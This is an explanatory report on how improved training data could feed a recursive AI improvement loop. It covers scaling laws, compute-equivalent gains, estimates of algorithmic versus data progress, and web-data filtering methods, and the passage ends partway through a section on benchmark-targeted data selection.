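# How far better training data can drive recursive AI improvement

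## Training data, scaling laws and the idea of a data loop

Recursive AI improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. One way this could happen is through training data. Language models get most of their knowledge from text, and developers now use other language models to help prepare that text by grading and rewriting web pages, writing exercises and marking the answers. A model that does this work well should yield a better successor, which might do the work better still. The importance of this loop depends on how much a model trained with a given amount of computing power can gain from better data, and on whether those gains compound.

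### The stages of training and their data

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce this loss. The average loss on held-out text, which is not used in training, measures how well the model predicts and is also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards most other techniques in the field as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

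Large commercial developers publish little about their data, but an open project at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence publishes nearly everything. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), covers six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The project pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. About 10 trillion of the project's pretraining tokens are synthetic, meaning a model wrote them.

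Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, higher-quality body of text. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but in practice it covers whatever comes between pretraining and the final stages. The K2 flagship's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, roughly 11% of the total for its first two stages. The data included long documents, worked reasoning, code, instructions with responses, and records of models using tools. The share varies considerably between developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's open models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training and another 50 to 100 billion of long documents. The last two together make up about 3% of the total.

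The next stage, post-training, has two main parts: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, the model makes the attempts, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The K2 flagship was trained this way on tasks in software sandboxes, with a search engine and with simulated users, and a verifier scored each outcome. A verifier is anything that judges a model's output by a signal other than the model's own probabilities, such as a test suite or a proof checker. During reinforcement learning, a model therefore already produces much of the data it learns from.

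### The scaling law

Before spending months of machine time, developers want to know what loss a run will reach. The formula they mostly use goes back to Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) refitted the same form on newer text, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters.

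| Symbol | Meaning | Hoffmann and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Loss on held-out text | | |
| N | Number of parameters | | |
| D | Number of training tokens, each fresh | | |
| E | Loss of an ideal predictor | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| A, α | Size of the penalty for a finite model, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4, 0.34 | 205, 0.283 |
| B, β | Size of the penalty for finite data, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7, 0.28 | 16,597, 0.435 |

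The two columns come from different texts, so the lower E in the second is no sign of progress.

The same two quantities give the training compute, C, in arithmetic operations: C = 6ND. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this rule with a full count of operations and found it accurate to within about 10% for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters.

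Chinchilla, the model used to test the law, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C was about 5.9 × 10^23. With the 2022 constants, the penalty for model size is 0.08, the penalty for finite data is 0.16, and the loss is 1.94, which means the model gives the right token a probability of about one in seven (as a geometric mean). Gopher, an older model, used similar compute but had four times as many parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens. The same calculation gives it a loss of 1.99, and Chinchilla did beat it on a wide range of tests.

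Returns diminish because each penalty shrinks by a fixed proportion with every doubling. Doubling Chinchilla's training text would have reduced its loss by 0.029, and doubling it again, which requires twice as much additional text, would have reduced it by a further 0.024. Halving the data penalty takes about twelve times the tokens with the 2022 constants and about five times with the 2026 ones. Halving the whole gap between L and E takes roughly 90 times the compute with the 2022 constants and nearly 60 times with the 2026 ones, if N and D grow together in the best proportion.

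E is the loss that would remain even if a model assigned every continuation its true probability, because some text, such as the surname a novelist picks for a new character, cannot be predicted with certainty. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. More text of the same kind shrinks only B/D^β, so with unlimited text a model of Chinchilla's size would still have a loss of about 1.77, which is E plus the penalty for its size. If the training text differs from the test text, part of the fitted E is a penalty for the mismatch, and better-matched data can remove that part. Better data might also lower B or raise β, and the 2022 paper urged later work to try for higher exponents.

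The exact floor is unknown, and Qin and colleagues give a 95% interval for E of 1.0 to 1.6. Capability can also keep improving even if loss stops falling. In a November 2026 analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open models with equal pretraining loss and found that their scores on a combined capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. The rise most likely came from post-training, which the scaling law does not cover.

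*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) described loss as falling as a pure power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 and no floor. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that, under this kind of law, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes some 10,000 times as many parameters. The 2020 work also led developers to enlarge models much faster than their training sets. The Chinchilla result overturned that advice and favoured growing both at about the same rate. The formula now in use includes a floor, E. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls it the most widely used form and traces it to work from 2020 by Rosenfeld and colleagues. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) confirms that leaving out E badly distorts the exponents, but finds that the two-variable formula fits worse than a neural network trained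 to predict the loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the formula's forecasts get worse the further they extend beyond the range of compute used to fit it.

That weakness matters for data because developers use these laws to decide what to train on. The K2 team trained 33 small models on each of three candidate mixtures, fitted the laws, and projected benchmark scores for a model about twenty times larger than any in the fit, trained on some 340 times more tokens. The mixture rich in instruction data ranked first in actual runs at 1.5 billion parameters but last in the projection to 32 billion, and the team chose a mixture with more web text. *K2-Horizon* puts the projected gap between best and worst at only about two benchmark points, small enough that an extrapolation this long could have the order wrong. Still, which data is better evidently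 depends on the size of the model, and a gain measured in a small experiment may not hold at full scale.

### The data loop and its four channels

The loop starts with a finished model, which its developers use to prepare training data for the next one. They assemble the results into a corpus, test data mixtures in small runs, train the successor, and compare it with its predecessor on held-out text and benchmarks. If the successor is better, it takes over the data work and the cycle repeats. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider cycle that also includes improving answers at the time of use. It reserves the word "self-improvement" for processes that run without continuing human correction and in which each round builds on the last. In the data loop described here, though, people may take part at any step. Models can contribute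 to the loop in four ways.

The oldest of these is selection. A language model rates a sample of web pages, say for educational value. A small classifier that takes little compute to run learns to reproduce the ratings and then scores billions of pages. The K2 team ran three quality classifiers, one of them trained this way, over 7.75 billion web documents and kept each document's best score, which placed about 980 billion of 6.75 trillion tokens in the top tier. Selection adds no text and can only change which existing tokens a model trains on.

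Models also write training data. For *K2-Horizon*, two models from other developers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions to about 250 million mathematics problems, and GPT-OSS wrote 259 million programming tasks. Models tend to repeat the same tasks, so the team added to each prompt a random programming concept, a snippet of real code and randomly chosen attributes such as difficulty and field of application. Even so, 73% of the tasks ended by wishing the solver good luck, and the team had to remove the phrase. Because other models wrote the data, this is distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Self-training is the stricter case, in which a model's output is used to train that same model or a successor of similar strength. Commercial developers also use synthetic text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable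 5 lists text generated by other models among the training data but does not give the amount.

A third channel is checking, and practice is divided. The K2 team left most of its synthetic pretraining text unverified. It argues that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps, and that strict filtering would discard those steps and much of the variety. When a short program could test whether a response followed an instruction, such as a word limit, the team kept only the responses that passed. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) examines a model that writes solutions, judges them itself and trains on those it accepts. Training on the unfiltered solutions could make the model worse, and stricter checking improved the results. The two positions are compatible if errors do more harm when the model being trained made them, or when they appear late in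 training, but neither work establishes whether this is so.

In the fourth channel, a model devises a better filter, a better recipe for synthetic text or a better rule for mixing sources, instead of producing the data itself. One good method can improve every later corpus, so this channel could have the longest-lasting effect, but it is the least developed of the four in the published record. Yang and colleagues describe pipelines designed entirely by models as a future possibility. For K2, people devised the random attributes, wrote a special compression program to measure variety, and found many of the faults by reading documents.

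AI systems can also speed up AI development in ways that fall outside the data loop. A change of architecture alters what a model gets from the same text. For example, one K2 model with a new attention design nearly matches another trained on identical data while using about a seventh of the parameters per token. Better chips make each unit of compute (C) cheaper without changing the scaling law. Better research code lets staff run more experiments or waste less machine time. These categories overlap with the data loop, since faster software for running models also makes synthetic text cheaper. The usual statistics do not separate them either. Epoch AI, a research group, notes in an essay on software progress that the common term "algorithmic progress" includes gains from data.

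### Two questions

Researchers express the improvement from better data as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement. The size of the gain depends on which compute is counted, and the formula C = 6ND leaves out the compute used to make the data. Writing a token takes a forward pass, which is about two operations per parameter. A model that writes text for a successor of its own size therefore adds roughly a third to the compute needed to train on that text, and more if it discards many drafts. Qin and colleagues leave this addition out of their compute figures. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that AI companies devote around 20% of their compute to generating data.

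The other question is whether the gain from one round makes the next round's gain larger, smaller or negative. Gains could grow because a better model is better at editing, writing and checking training data. The formal condition for this is that research output rises faster than further improvements get harder to find. Gains could shrink because the first filter removes the worst pages and leaves less for the next one to remove. They could turn negative if each generation of models learns the errors of the last and loses some of its variety, which is known as model collapse.

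Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's record of its models' loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year. Other things being equal, diminishing returns should have slowed the decline, but the loss figures alone cannot separate the effect of better data from that of more compute or better architecture.

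Opinions differ on where the loop leads. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought told Transformer that the market "will find a way" past any shortage of data, and he expects models to learn general skills mostly from digital environments. Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, replies that much of what an automated researcher would need to learn exists only in people's heads or would have to come from studies nobody has run yet, and that collecting it would take months or years. They disagree about how much of the necessary information models can produce and check for themselves, and how much has to come from people and the physical world.

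## Compute-equivalent gain and the share of progress due to data

A cleaner corpus, a new architecture and a better optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) all let a developer reach a given performance with less training compute. Compute-equivalent gain puts these different improvements on one scale, so researchers can ask how much of recent progress came from data.

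### Definition

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) calculate the gain by comparing the performance of two models trained with the same compute, C. The first is trained in the ordinary way, using the best balance of parameters and tokens, and the second is trained with the improvement added. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that the ordinary method would need to match the second model.

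*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number with a function of compute, f(C). A new method has gain f(C) if it needs only C/f(C) units of compute to match the old method's performance at C. The two definitions agree when the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the gain at C depends on whether C is the old method's compute budget or the new one's.

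### Why tokens worth q times as much give a q-fold gain

Suppose that curation makes each token as useful as q ordinary ones. A model trained on D curated tokens then reaches the loss that the scaling law predicts for qD ordinary tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β.

The effective data is D′ = qD. The model still processes only D tokens, so the compute is still C = 6ND, and 6ND′ = qC. Minimising this loss with a budget of C is therefore the same problem as minimising the ordinary loss over N and D′ with a budget of qC. This makes the compute-equivalent gain exactly q, for any constants and at any scale.

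To get the full gain from better data, a developer has to train a larger model on fewer tokens. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, doubling the value of each token calls for about 37% more parameters and 27% fewer tokens. Keeping the old balance would still yield a gain of 1.94 out of a possible 2, but only about 7 out of a possible 10 if tokens were worth ten times as much.

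The result depends on q staying constant, but q falls as D grows if curation leaves too few good tokens for a large run. Better data may also lower E by removing the part that comes from a mismatch between training and test text. In that case, above some scale, no amount of ordinary text will reach the same loss, and the gain has no finite value.

### The choice of test

Using published results, Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a large model on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific and mathematical text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and more than 67 on mathematics tests. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences, they found a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Gains this large arise because general training teaches a particular skill slowly, so data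 aimed at that skill replaces a great deal of general training. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute.

Loss is a broader measure, but it is hard to use for comparing datasets. If each model is tested on a held-out part of its own corpus, one corpus may be easier to predict than the other. Testing both models on a fixed text, such as Wikipedia, favours the one whose corpus is more like that text. Gundlach and colleagues give this difficulty as one reason their experiments compare architectures and training methods but not datasets.

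Reading a gain off a graph can add a further error. *LeRoPE* (2026), which proposes a new way for a model to encode the positions of words, estimated the compute saved by joining the baseline's losses with straight lines against the logarithm of compute. The true curve flattens as compute grows, so a straight line between two points lies above it and overstates how much compute the baseline needs to reach a given loss. Neighbouring runs differed in compute by a factor of ten or more, and the paper warns that its multipliers are too high.

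### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced after 2017. They trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and fitted the loss above the floor, L − E, to a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

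The two definitions of the gain also give different values here. The fitted curves give a gain of roughly 7 if the LSTM is trained with 10^16 operations, and roughly 15 if the Transformer is.

Most other changes had little effect on the exponent. When the team reverted four later refinements to a modern Transformer, including its activation function and learning-rate schedule, the exponent hardly moved, and the four together were worth only a factor of 1.33. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of parameters and tokens account for 88% of that gain. The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the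 total would range from 485 to about 36,000.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The team considers a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model handles each token. Their gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. No new invention is introduced within the series, so the 63% reflects growing compute.

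The share of progress due to data therefore also depends on scale. If better data gives a constant-factor gain, its share shrinks as the Transformer's advantage grows. If better data also improves the scaling exponents, its gain grows with scale too, and its share could rise or fall. Gundlach and colleagues take their figures on data from earlier work. They note that the efficiency of most historical web datasets differs by no more than a factor of three at 10^20 to 10^22 operations, although the developers of DCLM, a newer corpus, claim a tenfold gain.

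### Which costs to count

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, shows how much the accounting can change a result. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes a student model with 66 million parameters, trained to reproduce the output probabilities of the 110-million-parameter BERT-base while also predicting missing words. The student scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, or 97% of BERT-base's 79.5.

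In a February 2026 review of software progress for Epoch AI, Anson Ho repeats an estimate that DistilBERT needed 3% of BERT's training compute, a thirty- to fortyfold gain. The DistilBERT paper doesn't give this figure. It reports that DistilBERT trained on eight GPUs for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours, and compares this with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained relative of BERT that took 1,024 GPUs for a day. DistilBERT therefore used 2.9% as many GPU-hours as RoBERTa, so the 3% may come from a comparison with RoBERTa instead of BERT.

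Even if the 3% is right, it excludes the compute used to train the teacher, BERT. The student learned to match BERT's probabilities, and its starting parameters came from every second layer of BERT. With random starting parameters, the student scored 3.7 points lower on GLUE. If training BERT took compute T, training both models took 1.03T, and the gain is 0.97, slightly worse than no improvement. If ten students had been trained from the same teacher, the gain would have been 1/(0.03 + 1/10), or 7.7, and with a hundred students it would have been 25. All these figures overstate the gain, because they treat 97% of BERT's score as equal to the full score, and a smaller BERT could have reached 77.0 with less compute than T.

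*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds more generally that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, if the teacher already exists or will train several students. Epoch AI's review adds a limit that matters for a data loop. If a developer's largest run so far used 10^25 operations, distillation can reproduce that model's capabilities with less compute, but it does not let another run of the same size reach higher ones.

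The same calculation applies to other ways of preparing data. If the preparation uses a fraction h of the training compute and the resulting data is used in k training runs, a nominal gain of g becomes g/(1 + h/k). Generating synthetic text with a model as large as the one being trained adds about a third to the compute, so a nominal gain of 2 becomes 1.5 for a single run and 1.94 if ten runs share the text. This formula leaves out failed experiments and the wages of people who write and check examples.

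### Data against models

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms. In Millidge's experience, few recent purely algorithmic changes had a large effect. The two most important, mid-training and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, both depend on suitable datasets. Meanwhile, developers replaced nearly uncurated web text with material that closely matches the tasks they care about, much of it synthetic. They also paid experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge puts the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each.

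The main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge credits its training data, which is larger and better matched to the tests. Training on more data also takes more compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge likens the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, and expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts and old spam. If so, part of the gain comes from a better fit between training data and tests, and the compute-equivalent gain could be below 1 on a test of forum trivia.

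Millidge bases this judgement on experience and suggests checking it by training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with compute fixed. In September 2026 Patel and Han published a larger version of that experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and an open model recipe that represented public knowledge at the time. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, at compute levels from 10^17 to 10^19 operations.

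At each compute budget, they varied the model's size to find the best balance of parameters and tokens. They used one tokenizer and one context length throughout and tuned the learning rates. They could not compare losses across different corpora, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They ran at least three random seeds for each point on the scaling curves. They calculated each gain by dividing the reference budget by the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or corpus matched the reference score.

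| | Gain, 2019–2025 | Gain per year | Natural logarithm of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 2.48 |
| Models | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.87 | 3.79 |
| Both changed together | 15 | 1.57 | 2.71 |

Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times more gain from data than from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. But gains of this kind multiply, so they should be compared by their logarithms. If the model improvements had saved no compute, their gain would be 1, and the same division would give a ratio of 12 even though all the gain came from data. In logarithms, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as models, or 65% of the total if the two gains simply multiply.

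The separate gains from changing the recipe and the corpus do not simply multiply, as the last two rows of the table show. Changing both reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 15 over the six years, a third of the product of the separate gains. Random error is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the separate gains multiply to 26 even at the low ends of their reported error ranges, while the high end for the joint gain is 20.

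Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of all 49 combinations, each run once at 3.16 × 10^18 operations. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the corpus explains 88% of the variance in the scores. But this implies that the compute savings multiply only if the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute in every combination, and multiple-choice scores flatten out near the level of guessing. To show a gain of 44 from a reference budget of 10^19, the 2025 combination would have to match the 2019 one with only 2.3 × 10^17 operations, near the bottom of the range, where either improvement may be worth less. The joint figure also compares opposite corners of the grid, where any interaction would be strongest, and a good overall fit can hide an interaction there.

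The two improvements may also overlap. For example, a more stable recipe might be harmed less by junk text, so cleaning the corpus would help less. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the model alone, where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but the combined gain was 7.9. They had measured many of the separate gains by removing one component from a modern model, which they compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

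With an interaction of this size, the share due to data depends on which change comes first. If new data comes first, it gives a gain of 12, and new models multiply that by 1.25 to reach 15. If new models come first, they give a gain of 3.7, and new data multiplies that by about 4. A Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory, averages each change's contribution over the possible orders. On Patel and Han's figures, it gives a gain of about 7 for data and 2.2 for models, or 72% and 28% of the total on a log scale. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* applied the method to image classification and attributed about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger datasets. A project proposed on the funding site Manifund would apply it to language models at several scales. It would also have models of different ability write training sets, then compare the student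 models trained on each set, which would directly test one link of the data loop.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its result applies to leading models. Its largest compute budget was about 60,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and Patel and Han expect larger ones to benefit less from strict filtering. Much model research aims to keep very large runs stable and affordable, which doesn't help a run of 10^19 operations. The recipes start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the experiment leaves out the switch to Transformers, the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important.

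Other features of the experiment may lead it to understate the gain from data. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations uses about 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText already has about 9 billion, so the experiment captures little of the benefit of later corpora being larger. It also leaves out synthetic text and examples written by experts, since most of the corpora are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 corpus with many scientific papers, patents and computer programs, did worse on OLMES than those trained on OpenWebText, but might well have done better on a programming test.

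### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a rougher method and reaches a more even split. He sorts software progress into five kinds: better learning algorithms, techniques that reduce the compute needed for long inputs, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that add abilities more than they improve efficiency. He guesses that learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer, have improved by less than tenfold since 2018. Hardware tuning can greatly improve efficiency, but the gains are limited because a chip's utilization can't exceed 100%.

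As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training it to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests takes $73 of computing, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from data. Without the hardware, the saving is a factor of 100, and data accounts for 45% of it on a logarithmic scale. The four factors are guesses that Byrnes chose to fit the total, so they show only that such a split is possible.

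Even with real models, it is hard to tell how much progress is due to data, as the discussion under the essay shows. One commenter noted that Gopher, from 2021, matched two later model families on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, and that no published technique obviously explained it. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus had about twenty times as much text from books. Unpublished methods could also be the cause, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

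Another commenter objected to treating data and algorithms as separate categories. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, so its algorithm produced its training data. By the same reasoning, a better way of generating synthetic text could count as progress in algorithms. Much of what a data loop would produce falls into this overlap, so estimates of the share of progress due to data will depend on whether researchers count it as data or algorithms.

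### Estimates of yearly software progress

Most estimates of total software progress come from the records of existing models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to results from 231 models on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older test collection. In this law, effective parameters and effective data both grow exponentially with the calendar year. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. From 2012 to 2023, it fell by a factor of about 22,000.

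That figure is weak evidence about data quality. In this model, effective data grows both when the text improves and when a new method learns more from the same text, and a fixed test on Wikipedia text misses much of what better corpora are meant to improve. Readers of Millidge's essay took the gap between 22,000 and the total found by Gundlach and colleagues as a measure of what data had contributed. A co-author of the Gundlach paper replied in the discussion that the team makes no such claim, because both totals are based on loss, and how loss relates to practical performance is poorly understood.

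Epoch AI's review presents this estimate alongside later ones by Scher, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by another group that Ho led in 2025. The later estimates also mostly reflect pretraining, though they include some gains from post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho's 2025 group, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
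| Ho's 2025 group, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |

Ho's best guess, counting post-training, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. One common method is to pick a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, often with only a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Treating that pair as a trend would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

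The statistical models typically assume that all developers have equally good software at any one time. Whitfill has pointed out that if developers with better software also use more compute, such a model understates software progress by attributing part of it to compute. If they use less compute, the model overstates software progress. Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his 2024 estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4x a year, but Byrnes suspects that this includes some double counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, sees their utilisation drop from 60% to 40% and then restores it, the recovery looks like a 1.5x gain but is also counted in the company's compute growth.

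A rate of 10 a year would make DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier. Ho doubts that the differences in architecture could explain so much, and he suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale together explain most of it. Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57 a year is far lower, but it excludes post-training, synthetic text and large-scale effects. Part of the difference may also come from how compute is counted. When a small model learns from a larger one's output, its recorded training compute usually leaves out the larger model, so the same omission that inflates DistilBERT's gain can inflate the estimated rate for the whole field.

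## Data selection and pruning

Selection only discards text, so its benefit is limited by how much poor text the pool contains and how well a filter can find it.

### From a web crawl to a training set

Developers usually begin with deduplication and simple rules. They find exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each document's text. For near-copies they often use MinHash, which gives each document a small set of hash values that similar documents are likely to share. Suffix arrays sort every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other even when they come from otherwise different documents. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) lists these among the standard methods, along with rules on document length, the ratio of symbols to words, and leftover menus and error messages.

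Filters of this kind remove most of the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl remained after each of five filters.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of eight common English words | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages with few duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
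| English | Pages that a language classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and some similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The quality classifier in the last row is a fastText model, a small program that judges a document by its words and short phrases. Its developers trained it to distinguish ordinary web text from a mix of answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instructions and responses. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), they chose this mix by testing one candidate after another against benchmarks.

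Large language models can also rate pages, but *MiniCPM4* (2025) notes that classifiers built on them take far more compute to run than fastText. The method in *TBDFiltering* (2026) avoids rating every page by grouping similar pages into clusters, estimating the quality of each cluster and keeping the best clusters.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) shows that a quality classifier gives the highest scores to text least like ordinary web text, so a high-scoring page may not resemble the high-quality examples as a whole. The classifier effectively filters the high-quality set too. This explains how filtering can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on the set it is supposed to imitate, a result that the survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports. Classifiers can also make systematic errors. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights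 on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that they may discard good text in dialect or colloquial language.

### Quality for a particular test

There is no general way to rank a mathematical proof against a poem as training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that every data filter has a target, whether or not its designers name one, and proposes benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) to make the target explicit. BETR first converts benchmark questions and 10 million sampled web documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank for any question. It trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth and uses the classifier to score the whole pool. The questions come from the benchmarks' training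 sets, not from the test sets later used to evaluate the model.

To compare BETR with other filters, the researchers trained more than 500 models, 53 for each dataset, using between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations per model. For each benchmark, they fitted one curve to predict loss on that benchmark from model size and number of tokens, and another to predict accuracy from that loss. Each filter kept about a tenth of the tokens. On the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool, BETR gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8 over the DCLM-Baseline filter and 4.7 over no further filtering. On Nemotron-CC, a pool that includes some synthetic text, the gains were 2.5 and 4.7. Both pools had already gone through basic cleaning, so the gains of 4.7 don't include any gain from that cleaning.

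The gain also varied between tests. On Nemotron-CC it was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. A likely reason is that the science facts appear in particular documents, while almost any text gives practice with pronouns.

The figures above come from models tested on the same ten benchmarks, called Core, that guided the selection. The researchers also chose data to match 39 other benchmarks, called Noncore, and tested both kinds of model on both sets. These models had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

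| Selection method | Core score | Noncore score |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

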